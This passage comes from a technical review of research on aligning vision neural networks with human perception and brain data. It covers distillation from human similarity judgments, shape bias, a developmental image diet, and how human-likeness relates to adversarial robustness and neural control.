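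The teacher is a stronger network than most of the students, and learning from a stronger network usually helps, so human knowledge may not account for all of these gains. In the preprint of the same study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested this by distilling the teacher with and without its human-fitted map. They concluded that the one-shot gains came "in large part" from the teacher and the distillation method. The human data added a smaller but statistically significant gain, which appeared in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset.

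The human judgments are essential for making a network agree with people, but they help only modestly with recognition. The teachers with and without human data also seem to teach different things. The researchers picked the 200 same-category image pairs on which the two teachers' students disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the content of each pair was. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the human-tuned student and at −0.12 with those from the other, which seemed to rely more on colour and style. The gap would be smaller for typical images, because these pairs were chosen for maximum disagreement.

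Other controls in the preprint clarify what the method needs:

- Tuning students directly on the THINGS judgments almost always reduced their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet to below its starting level. It also produced lower agreement with THINGS itself than AligNet did.
- A network with random weights, trained only on AligNet triplets, nearly caught up with the others on the broad categories of BREEDS. But it got only about 27% one-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. The triplets add global structure and can't replace ordinary training.
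- Among three transformers trained on ImageNet labels, larger ones gained more. With ten examples per category, the smallest improved by an average of 2.4 points and the largest by 8.3.

But the networks that were strongest to begin with gained the least. SigLIP became slightly worse on blurred or noisy photographs and on drawings of objects. Its successor, SigLIP2, changed little or got worse on the tests with unusual ImageNet-style images, though it still improved on most tests of learning from few examples. The teacher came from the same family as these two networks, so they had less to learn from it. A stronger teacher might bring further gains.

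### Judgments of appearance

THINGS judgments mostly reflect what objects are, but two photographs of the same kind of object can also differ in pose, layout or colour. To collect judgments about these differences for *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make about 20,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations on the same category. People said which variation looked more like the reference.

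Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that are almost automatic and shared by everyone, so they kept only the triplets on which people were consistent. They then tuned existing vision networks on these judgments so that the preferred variation was closer to the reference than the other one. The resulting similarity measure, DreamSim, predicted 96.16% of the judgments. This is far above the 67% ceiling for THINGS, mainly because the filtering removed the cases on which people disagree. DreamSim relies heavily on the foreground object and on meaning, but it is also sensitive to colour and layout, which the original networks tend to neglect.

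Sundaram and colleagues (2024) later tested whether networks tuned in this way are better at other tasks. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), the tuned networks beat the untuned ones at counting objects, finding the same object in other photographs and dividing an image into its parts. These tasks depend on layout and the identity of particular objects, the kind of information in the DreamSim judgments. The THINGS judgments helped most with broad categories and had little effect or did slight harm on fine-grained ones. The benefit seems to depend on whether the judgments and the task concern the same level of detail.

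### Is more alignment always better?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argued for a U-shaped relation in which networks that agree with people a great deal, or very little, should learn better from a few examples than networks in between.

The argument comes from information theory, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose a person and a network each judge whether image A is more like B or more like C, with both answers equally common, and they agree with probability a. The network's answer then provides

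1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about the person's. At a = 0.5, the result is zero, because the network's answer is no better than a coin flip. At a = 0.9 it is 0.53 bits, and at a = 0.1 it is also 0.53 bits, since a learner could simply reverse the network's answers. The labels in a classification task come from people, so a representation with more information about human judgments makes them easier to learn from few examples.

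Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks and reported the predicted U-shaped relationship between a network's alignment with humans and its ability to learn from little data. If they are right, alignment can help a network learn from few examples, but it isn't the only way to do so. Making a very unhuman network slightly more human-like could also make it worse at first.

As Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) point out, the comparison used networks that were not trained to be human-like, so other differences between the networks may explain part of the pattern. The pattern also doesn't predict the effect of a particular training method. The naive and gLocal maps both reached 60.1% agreement on THINGS, but the naive map sharply reduced five-shot accuracy and the gLocal map improved it.

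### Training on where people look for evidence

Similarity judgments show which images people group together, but not which parts of an image they use. A network may classify a photograph as a wolf because of the snow behind the animal, while a person looks at its head. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image that people use.

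People marked the regions of ImageNet photographs that were most useful for recognising the object. Averaging their marks gives a map H, with high values in important regions. The network's map, G, is calculated from the gradient of the correct category's score with respect to the pixels, so it is high wherever a small change in a pixel would change the score a lot. Such maps are often called attention maps, but they are unrelated to self-attention in transformers.

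In simplified form, the training loss is

L = L_task + λ · Σ ‖N(G) − N(H)‖²

where L_task is the usual classification loss. N puts both maps on a common scale and sets their below-average regions to zero, because the two maps are in different units and only the important regions should count. The sum runs over several versions of the maps, from fine to coarse, so the network gets some credit for relying on roughly the right area even if the exact pixels differ. In the wolf example, a network that depends on the snow has a high G where H is zero. Training lowers the weight on the snow and raises it on the head. The two terms use the same photographs, so the classification loss can stop the network from matching the maps at the expense of accuracy.

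Fel and colleagues first compared 84 networks trained on ImageNet and found that agreement with human attention maps had declined as accuracy improved. Their harmonized networks became both more accurate and more human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found a similar decline in agreement with people's ratings of distorted images. Increasing the size of vision transformers, training them longer and using stronger data augmentation all reduced the match with human perception. These results suggest that better classification won't by itself make networks more human-like, although Fel and colleagues' method suggests that the trade-off is avoidable.

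The other effects of human-like attention are less clear. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how easily people could interpret the features of vision networks and compared this with three kinds of alignment with humans. Networks that matched human judgments of coarse similarity had more interpretable features. Agreement with the image regions that people attend to had no significant relation to interpretability, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.30. But the reported p-values suggest that only about six networks were compared, which is too few to detect a moderate effect. Harmonization may also affect resistance to adversarial attacks, but it trains the same gradient that attackers use, so any gain needs checking for gradient masking.

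### Context, disagreement and human error

AligNet, DreamSim and the 2023 maps give each image one fixed representation, so the similarity between two images never changes, but people's judgments depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. The horse and cart could go with the dog, as animals, or with the canoe, as vehicles. After seeing a picture of a deer, people picked the canoe as the odd one out.

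Born and colleagues modelled this with a matrix A that depends on the context image c:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢ · A(c) xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations of the two images after a learned map like the one in AligNet, scaled to length 1. A small one-layer network computes A(c) from the representation of the context image. If A(c) is the identity matrix, s is the ordinary similarity. A penalty during training keeps A(c) fairly close to the identity.

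Suppose a representation has only two dimensions, animal and vehicle. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1), and the horse and cart (0.7, 0.7). Without context, the horse and cart has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, so the dog and the canoe are equally likely to be the odd one out. If adding the deer as context doubles the weight of the animal dimension and halves that of the vehicle dimension, the horse and cart's similarity to the dog becomes 1.4 and to the canoe 0.35. The exponential formula then gives the canoe a 63% probability of being the odd one out, up from 40%.

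The judgments came from an earlier experiment in which people saw nine images and picked the two most similar to the central image. Born and colleagues rearranged these answers into triplets, with the central image as context. They tested three vision networks, each in its original form and after AligNet training. In all six cases, context improved the prediction of human choices, by up to 15% over a version with the same learned map but no context.

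AligNet training therefore did not remove the need for context. The study measured only agreement with people, so it doesn't show that context-sensitive similarity helps a network recognise objects. The model also covers only one kind of context, leaving out what a person has just seen and what they are trying to do, both of which affect judgments. And it treats similarity as symmetrical, while psychologists have long known that people may find A more like B than B like A.

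Disagreement between people is harder to deal with. AligNet's soft targets record that people disagree about a triplet, but not whether everyone is unsure or two groups are each certain of different answers. Hebart and colleagues' repeated trials suggest that stable personal differences play a part. A network trained on the pooled answers learns a compromise that may match nobody exactly. The Levels test can't show whether the compromise fits other populations, because its participants were all aged 18 to 50, fluent in English and recruited from one website.

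Training on human judgments can also copy human mistakes. If people tend to group dolphins with sharks, a network that learns this becomes more human-like but less accurate about how animals are related. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, and that perfect alignment may not always be desirable. AligNet adds a second source of error, since its 10 million labels come from the teacher, which matches people on fewer than two thirds of the THINGS triplets. Some of the mismatches are unavoidable noise, but others are the teacher's mistakes, which the students learn as if they were human judgments.

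## Changing the training images to make networks rely on shape

Training on brain recordings or human judgments changes what a network learns to produce. Engineers can instead keep the labels and architecture and alter the training photographs, which is often cheaper because it needs no new data from people or animals. Most work of this kind tries to make networks recognise objects by shape, as people do.

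### The cue-conflict test

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues replaced the surface texture of objects in pictures with that of something else, for instance giving a cat the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. People nearly always chose the category that matched the shape ("cat"), while networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the one that matched the texture ("elephant"). Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) reported that four different networks labelled three such images "elephant", "can" and "clock", after their textures.

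The results of this cue-conflict test give a network's shape bias:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

A network's shape bias is the number of images it labels by shape, divided by the number it labels by either shape or texture. If a network labels 18 of 100 images by shape, 42 by texture and 40 as something else, its shape bias is 18/60 = 0.30. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds 0.90, while networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4.

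*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) had reported similar evidence a year earlier. It tested VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on 40 object silhouettes, each filled with the texture of a different object. The network's top prediction matched the shape for only five silhouettes. On average, the correct shape label ranked 209th among its predictions. The network relied on shape more for manufactured objects than for animals.

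The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who was not involved in the 2019 study, told Quanta Magazine that texture can be thought of as shape at a fine scale. An object's texture covers far more pixels than its outline, and a network's first layers detect small local features. Ordinary training also does little to make a network use more than texture, because in photographs elephant skin almost always belongs to an elephant.

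### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is the fraction of shape labels among the images that a network labels by either shape or texture. A network that labels 30 of 100 images by shape and 10 by texture has a shape bias of 0.75, while one that labels 60 by shape and 40 by texture has a shape bias of 0.60, although it recognises twice as many shapes.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on objects with swapped textures, whose shape was shown only by an outer contour. The networks chose the correct shape on 35% of trials and the correct texture on 27%, a shape bias of 0.56. People were right on 87% of trials when asked to name the shape and 56% when asked to name the texture. The tests differed because the networks were not told which cue to attend to, but their correct shape and texture answers together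 covered only 62% of trials, still below people's score for shape alone.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, proposed measuring shape recognition in absolute terms. Their visual anagrams are pairs of images made from the same pieces arranged differently, so that one shows, say, a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both.

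The 2019 conclusion is disputed. BIFOLD's *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an announcement from a Berlin research institute, describes work by Burgert, Stoll, Rota and Demir. They object that the cue-conflict test infers what a network relies on from which cues it prefers in hybrid images. They instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much recognition suffered. They concluded that convolutional networks are not biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear. Even if they are right, networks still use different information from people, who recognise objects by their overall form.

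### Restyled photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also proposed the first well-known remedy. They converted every ImageNet photograph to the style of a randomly chosen painting. An elephant might have the brushstrokes of a landscape painting, so texture no longer predicts the label, but the outline still does.

Training on these restyled images raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.22 to 0.81. It also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from about 76% to 60%, because texture helps identify real objects. Training on a mixture of original and restyled images recovered most of the loss.

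Later tests showed that restyling did little to protect networks against adversarial attacks. In Dapello and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on stylised images and added noise was barely more robust than an ordinary one. Restyling may also teach a network to ignore texture without teaching it to combine parts into a whole. Lu and colleagues found that a network trained this way mostly failed to recognise large shapes hidden in natural scenes.

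### A visual diet from birth to age 25

Newborns have blurred vision, with little contrast and almost no colour. Some researchers suspect that this poor early vision is useful because it forces the visual system to rely on overall form before fine detail becomes available. Children born with cataracts can have lasting difficulty perceiving the configuration of objects even after surgery, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because they missed part of this slow development.

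They built the idea into a procedure called the developmental visual diet (DVD). From published experiments, they estimated how three abilities change between birth and 25 years (300 months). Each training epoch, or pass through the images, corresponds to a simulated age of t months, and the training program degrades the images to suit that age. All the tests use clear images.

Blur imitates poor acuity, the ability to make out fine detail. An eye test might give a person's acuity as 20/600, which means that they need to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 600. For an image w pixels wide and an acuity of x, the blur has a width of

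σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

On an image 224 pixels wide, this is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels, which is barely noticeable, at 20/20.

A threshold imitates poor contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint differences in brightness. The program breaks the image into waves, as in the phase-scrambling experiments described earlier, and deletes every wave whose power is below

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(⌊t/λ⌋, 1)

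P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the image. C is human contrast sensitivity at age t, scaled from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the "max" keeps the denominator at 1 or above.

One version of the diet uses β = 0.0001 and λ = 100. Suppose C is 0.6 at 50 months. The denominator is 1, so T is 0.00004 · P_max, and the program deletes every wave with less than 1/25,000 of the strongest wave's power. If C is 0.9 at 200 months, the denominator is 2, and the program deletes only waves with less than 1/200,000 of that power. At C = 1 the threshold is zero, so the program deletes nothing.

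Colour develops by mixing a grey copy of the image with the original:

image = (1 − S) · grey + S · colour

Here S is the sensitivity to colour at that age, from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

The last setting, α, is the number of months that pass in each epoch. Training lasts 300 epochs, so at one month per epoch the 25 years span all of training. At four months per epoch, the images would reach adult quality after 75 epochs. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of α, β and λ on a small dataset and kept three: DVD-S, which favours shape bias (α = 1), DVD-P, which favours recognition performance (α = 4), and DVD-B, which balances the two (α = 2). They stress that the diet is an abstraction and does not reproduce what infants see.

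### Shape bias and its cost in accuracy

The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.34 | 63.0 |
| DVD-P | 0.70 | 65.0 |
| DVD-B | 0.83 | 58.7 |
| DVD-S | 0.90 | plotted without a stated figure |

DVD-P doubled shape bias and slightly improved accuracy, so a network can rely much more on shape without losing accuracy. Reaching the human range, however, lowered accuracy. DVD-B lost 4.3 percentage points, and Lu and colleagues chose DVD-S for its shape bias even though they had found that shape bias generally trades off against accuracy. On the smaller dataset used for tuning, shape bias was 0.32 for the ordinary network, 0.73 for DVD-P, 0.82 for DVD-B and 0.94 for DVD-S.

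Lu and colleagues picked the three settings partly by their scores on the cue-conflict images, so the figures for the small dataset could be slightly inflated. But the same settings worked on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning. DVD-B also substantially raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers.

The effect does not depend on labels either. Lu and colleagues trained DVD-B networks with SimCLR and BYOL, two self-supervised methods that teach a network to represent two altered versions of the same photograph similarly. Shape bias rose in the same way on all three datasets. Most of these comparisons use one trained network per condition, so small differences may reflect chance variation between training runs, but a rise from 0.34 to 0.83 is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

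### Contrast, blur and the order of the images

Earlier studies of infant-like training had mostly used blur. Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three changes to separate their effects. Blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, and blur with colour raised it to 0.44. All three changes together raised it to 0.85 in this experiment, and the contrast threshold alone produced about three quarters of that gain, raising it to 0.73. The contrast threshold also contributed most to robustness against corrupted images and attacks.

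Blur removes all fine detail, whereas the threshold removes anything faint, whether fine or coarse. In most photographs the strongest waves are coarse ones that outline large objects, so the threshold also removes much of the fine texture, but it can keep a sharp, high-contrast edge. Lu and colleagues found that strong coarse waves preserve an object's overall structure, while weak coarse waves look like texture with little recognisable shape. The weak effect of blur also fits Shao and colleagues' (2026) finding that blurring training images did not make networks more robust.

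A gradual threshold gave a shape bias similar to that of the crude all-or-nothing threshold. So did a version in which sensitivity differs between coarse and fine waves, as it does in people.

To test whether the order of the images matters, Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the same mixture of degraded images with the simulated ages shuffled. The network trained in the natural order, from worst images to best, made more shape choices and fewer texture choices, especially in the middle and later parts of training. The diet therefore has an effect beyond that of the distortions alone.

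Children have a strong shape bias by age two, and in DVD-B one appeared at a simulated age of about 20 months. This match depends on the choice to count each epoch as two months, so it is less impressive than it looks. Measured in epochs, the shape bias appeared within the first ten of 300 and lasted after the images became clear.

### Hidden shapes, damaged images and attacks

A network could score high on the cue-conflict test just because it has learned to ignore texture. IllusionBench is a harder test of shape, with 6,874 images in which the layout of a scene, such as a market or a forest, forms a large shape like a teapot. Lu and colleagues counted how often a network's answer matched the hidden shape.

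| Model | Answers matching the hidden shape (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 8.7 |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 14.3 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.1 |
| DVD-P | 16.4 |
| DVD-S | 36.2 |

The scene itself determined 20% of DVD-S's answers, compared with about 60% for the other models. These results are better evidence of shape-based recognition than the cue-conflict scores, because the test was not used to choose the settings. DVD-S still missed almost two thirds of the shapes, which people find easily.

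Three general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 scored lower than DVD-S: 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15.2% for GPT-4o and 12.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Lu and colleagues write that they prompted these models to look for the shape, but the prompt they print only asks for the best of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. For a picture of a market, the name of something in the market is a fair answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could find the shape if asked, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

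When Lu and colleagues blurred photographs of objects, DVD-B was about as accurate as people. In tests of 16 kinds of severe image damage, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under losses of quality such as heavy compression. The improvement under noise is more informative than the improvement under blur, because the diet includes blur but no noise.

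Lu and colleagues also attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). At the largest perturbation limit they used, accuracy fell to 11% for the ordinary network and 39% for DVD-B. Two single-step attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 17% and 13%, and DVD-B's to 40% and 32%. But the PGD limit was only 0.001 of the brightness range, almost the same as the one Dapello and colleagues used for networks matched to monkey IT.

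Lu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, or PGD at the usual budgets. Their "black-box" attacks added random noise to the images, whereas Square Attack searches for a change that fools the network. The trained networks contain no randomness and have no filter in front of them, which rules out two common causes of gradient masking. But masking can also arise from very large output scores, and AutoAttack would test for that. The 39% is good evidence of some extra resistance to very small changes, but it can't be compared with the scores on RobustBench.

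Adversarially trained networks held up well against the gradient attacks, as expected, but did worse than DVD-B on random noise and on most kinds of natural damage. DVD-B was about twice as accurate under heavy impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and its training took 4.62 times less computing time. However, adversarial training remains the better-tested defence against an attacker.

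### Learning from difficult viewing conditions

People may develop robust vision in infancy, but also by seeing blurred, dim and partly hidden objects throughout life. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* (2026), Frank Tong and Hojin Jang propose that human vision learns to be robust from these frequent encounters, and that networks trained on similar challenges should become more robust and more human-like. They suggest that everyday blur in particular may increase sensitivity to overall shape and reduce reliance on local texture.

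In 2021 Jang, McCormack and Tong found that noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel harms ordinary networks more than smoother noise does, while smoother noise harms people more. Training on noisy images brought the networks closer to the human pattern. The noise-trained networks also predicted how much noise people could tolerate in individual images, and had representations that matched scans of visual cortex better.

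In 2024 Jang and Tong reported similar benefits from training networks on a mixture of clear and blurred photographs. These networks predicted brain responses to objects better than ordinary ones. They also became more sensitive to shape and more tolerant of several kinds of noise that they had not been trained on.

Training that starts with blurred images and ends with clear ones has had less consistent results. Jang and Tong found in 2021 that networks trained this way to recognise faces stayed robust to blur, but networks trained to recognise objects lost their robustness as the images became clearer. They concluded that blurred vision in infancy can't by itself explain why adults recognise blurred objects. The developmental diet has a lasting effect on object recognition, but most of that effect comes from the contrast threshold, which those experiments did not include.

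The two explanations are compatible, because a person can have both blurred vision in infancy and poor viewing conditions throughout life. But the ecological hypothesis implies that difficult images should be mixed in throughout training, while the developmental one implies that they should come first. For shape bias, the results of the shuffled-order control favour putting them first. Tong and Jang expect further gains from training networks on information about three-dimensional scenes and shapes, which neither blur nor noise provides.

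### Choosing images by what matters to people

The objects shown in training images also introduce a bias. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 120 dog breeds but no category for people. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, built ecoset to reflect human concerns more closely. They chose concrete nouns that occur often in a 51-million-word collection of American film and television subtitles. The resulting 565 categories are at an everyday level of detail, such as "dog" instead of "beagle", and include man, woman and child.

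They trained ten copies each of two convolutional networks on ecoset and on ImageNet, and compared them with human brain scans using representational similarity analysis (RSA) without fitting. Ecoset training gave a better match to higher visual areas in both scan datasets, by up to 17 percentage points of the explainable variance, but made no consistent difference in early visual areas. Agreement with people's similarity judgments rose by about six points in the networks' final layers. Ecoset kept its advantage when they equalised the number of categories and images, so the advantage comes from which objects the images show and how finely the labels divide them.

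The improvement from training on ecoset was largest for people and animals, even though ImageNet has a higher proportion of living things (39% against 19%). The problem may be ImageNet's fine distinctions between breeds, since a network that has to separate 120 kinds of dog learns details that few people use. Mehrer and colleagues call the gains modest. Better categories also do not remove the reliance on texture. Lu and colleagues' ordinary network was trained on ecoset and still had a shape bias of only 0.34.

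### Guidance from a network that receives only shape

Restyling and the developmental diet both take information away from the images on which the final network trains. InBiaseD, which Gowda, Zonooz and Arani introduced in 2022, leaves those images intact and trains a second network alongside the first. The main network receives ordinary photographs. The second receives versions that contain little except outlines, made with a standard edge-detection filter. In simplified form, the main network minimises

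L = L_task + a · D(outputs) + b · D(representations)

L_task is the usual classification loss. The two D terms measure how far the main network's outputs and representations are from those of the shape network for the same photograph, and a and b are their weights. If the main network classifies a cat with unusual fur as a dog because of its texture, but the shape network classifies it as a cat, the second term pushes the main network towards "cat". The two networks are trained together, and the shape network is not needed afterwards.

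InBiaseD is a form of distillation, so the bias enters through the training targets as well as the images. Unlike a network trained only on outlines, the main network can still use colour and texture where they help. Gowda and colleagues reported better generalisation, lower texture bias and less reliance on shortcuts, which are accidental patterns such as a background that always accompanies one category. They also combined the method with adversarial training and found a better balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. Related methods supply shape information to networks that learn a sequence of tasks.

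The guidance is limited by how well the shape network has learned shape. Edge images preserve small contours, such as the outline of an eye or a patch of fur, so a network can learn to classify them from local details without using the overall shape.

### Over 200 networks tested on global shape

Two studies suggest that networks commonly fail to use an object's overall shape. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes so that local features survived but the overall configuration did not. This made people worse at recognizing the animals but barely affected the networks. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to configuration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people and over 1,000 models on objects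 whose outlines were broken into disconnected fragments. People stayed highly accurate, while most models were near chance. The exceptions were models trained on very large datasets.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broader comparison in *iScience*. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in several ways, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind was filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its usual outline. The researchers compared people to more than 200 networks of varying architecture and training.

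No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions. People did better than the networks whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Models trained on images with text were much more human-like overall, but they lost this advantage when Kato and colleagues disrupted the overall shape or tested that shape in isolation.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still easily named the cat or the butterfly. Most models failed completely and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or, as Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) also reported, a window grating. These answers describe the crosses fairly well, so the experiment, like the cue-conflict test, shows which cue dominates when two compete. The plain silhouettes are stronger evidence of a missing ability because they contain no competing texture.

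Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks that pass information only forwards will remain biased towards texture whatever images they learn from, and that only new architectures that combine information across the whole image can change that. The developmental diet is the best evidence against this claim, since a standard ResNet-50 trained on it reached a shape bias of 0.90 with no change to its architecture. But the network scored 36% on hidden shapes, so a weaker claim remains possible, that training images can shift a network's preference towards shape while the architecture limits how well it combines distant parts. Testing networks trained on the diet with Kato and colleagues' silhouettes, and repeating the diet with recurrent networks, would help to separate the two explanations.

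## Whether more human-like networks are harder to attack

Several of the methods covered so far made networks somewhat harder to fool, but the gains may not have come from making them more like brains or people. A broader test is to check whether, among many existing networks, those that most resemble biological vision also resist attacks best. Conversely, training a network to resist attacks might make it more human-like.

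### A comparison of 144 networks

Hoak and colleagues ran the broader test on 144 networks, after dropping the VOne models from their sample. Most were convolutional, but the sample also included vision transformers, self-supervised networks, adversarially trained networks and networks trained to rely on shape. They scored each network on 105 benchmarks from the Brain-Score library, grouped as neural, behavioural and "engineering". The engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, for instance on distorted photographs.

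They then attacked every network with AutoAttack at three budgets and checked how well the average score in each group predicted robust accuracy. The table gives the share of variance in robust accuracy that a straight-line fit explained. At 100%, the score would predict robust accuracy exactly.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
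| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Average likeness to brains or people therefore predicted robustness poorly. At the smallest attack budget, the engineering scores predicted it best, probably because a tiny attack leaves many answers unchanged, so robust accuracy still depends heavily on the network's original accuracy.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest budget, the best neural predictor was a network's match to the responses of V2 neurons to natural-looking textures. Shape bias on cue-conflict images also stayed positively correlated with robustness as the budget grew. At the smallest budget, networks that, like people, had trouble recognising silhouettes with rearranged parts tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues concluded that networks are harder to attack if they rely on shape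 and process texture much as the brain does.

The benchmarks that use human brain scans tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness. This doesn't contradict the work of Shao and colleagues, who made networks more robust by guiding them with brain scans, because we can't tell from a correlation across existing networks what happens when someone deliberately changes one.

The evidence for the individual benchmarks is also weaker than it appears. Hoak and colleagues plot the correlations on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4, and a rank correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variance in the rankings. The 105 benchmarks and three budgets give 315 correlations, so about 16 would pass the usual 5% significance test even if human-likeness and robustness were unrelated.

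The small budgets also mean that the results concern only resistance to very small changes. Tests on ImageNet usually allow changes of 4/255, which is four to 16 times as large. Hoak and colleagues reasonably chose small budgets, because a strong attack reduces most ordinary networks' accuracy to about zero and leaves almost no differences between them to correlate. In all three groups, the relation weakened as the attack grew stronger.

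A correlation also can't show that human-like processing causes robustness. Hoak and colleagues found that the robust networks had similar benchmark profiles, while the vulnerable ones varied widely, and they took this as a sign that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness. But the robust networks would also have similar profiles if they shared a training method. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate, since it makes networks robust and may also make them rely more on shape. A better test would be to train otherwise identical networks to match V2's texture responses to different degrees, and then attack them.

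### Using robust networks to change what people see

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same when an image changes slightly. It uses no human data, but human vision is also mostly unaffected by such changes, so the training might push a network towards features that people use.

If a network and people rely on similar features, an image that fools the network should also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by attacking several versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and others with adversarial training, and showing the altered images to people. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

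Changes designed to fool the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With changes generated from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Gaziv and colleagues also altered images, within the same limit on the size of the changes, so that people picked a prescribed category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a real picture from that category, within the same limit, had no effect. The method also worked on photographs from the internet (55%) and on random noise (70%).

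The allowed changes were large, however. Gaziv and colleagues limited the L2 norm of each change (the square root of the summed squares of the changes to every pixel value) to 30. Their images have 150,528 values, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, an evenly spread change of that size alters each value by 30/√150,528 = 0.077, or about 20/255. The effect is still remarkable, because random changes of this size don't alter what people see, but it doesn't show that people are easily fooled at the 4/255 or 8/255 common in tests of networks. People also needed a change about twice as large as a robust network did for the same effect.

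### Using robust networks to control neurons

A similar method works on individual recording sites in the brain. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face-responsive areas of monkey IT. They modelled the responses to 800 photographs as weighted sums of a network's units, once with an ordinary ResNet-50 and once with an adversarially trained one. Both versions predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

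They then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, so that the predicted response rose from low to high. The next day they showed these images to the monkey and measured the responses. The intended and measured responses correlated at 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. Each figure is an average over only five recording sites.

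Two models can predict equally well and still differ this much because features occur together in photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a face. Most faces come with hair, so a model that detects hair will predict the neuron's responses to photographs quite well. But when researchers use that model to increase the response, it adds more hair, and the neuron doesn't react. Prince and colleagues saw a difference of this kind. The robust network emphasised the contours of faces, and the ordinary one relied more on local textures such as hair and fur.

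The result holds for more networks and brain areas. In *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Wang (2025) described experiments with five macaques, ten networks and neurons in V3, V4 and IT. Most of the networks predicted responses to photographs similarly well, but adversarially trained versions of ResNet and the vision transformer were consistently good at controlling neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, published in October 2026, introduces the full study, in which the target firing rates far exceeded those that natural images produce.

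*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026) summarises two further findings from this work. Networks that failed to control neurons tended to add fine detail to images, which had less effect on the neurons. Some of these networks could still predict which images made with other networks would control the neurons. An ordinary network may therefore contain the useful features, but the image changes that most affect its prediction mostly involve other features.

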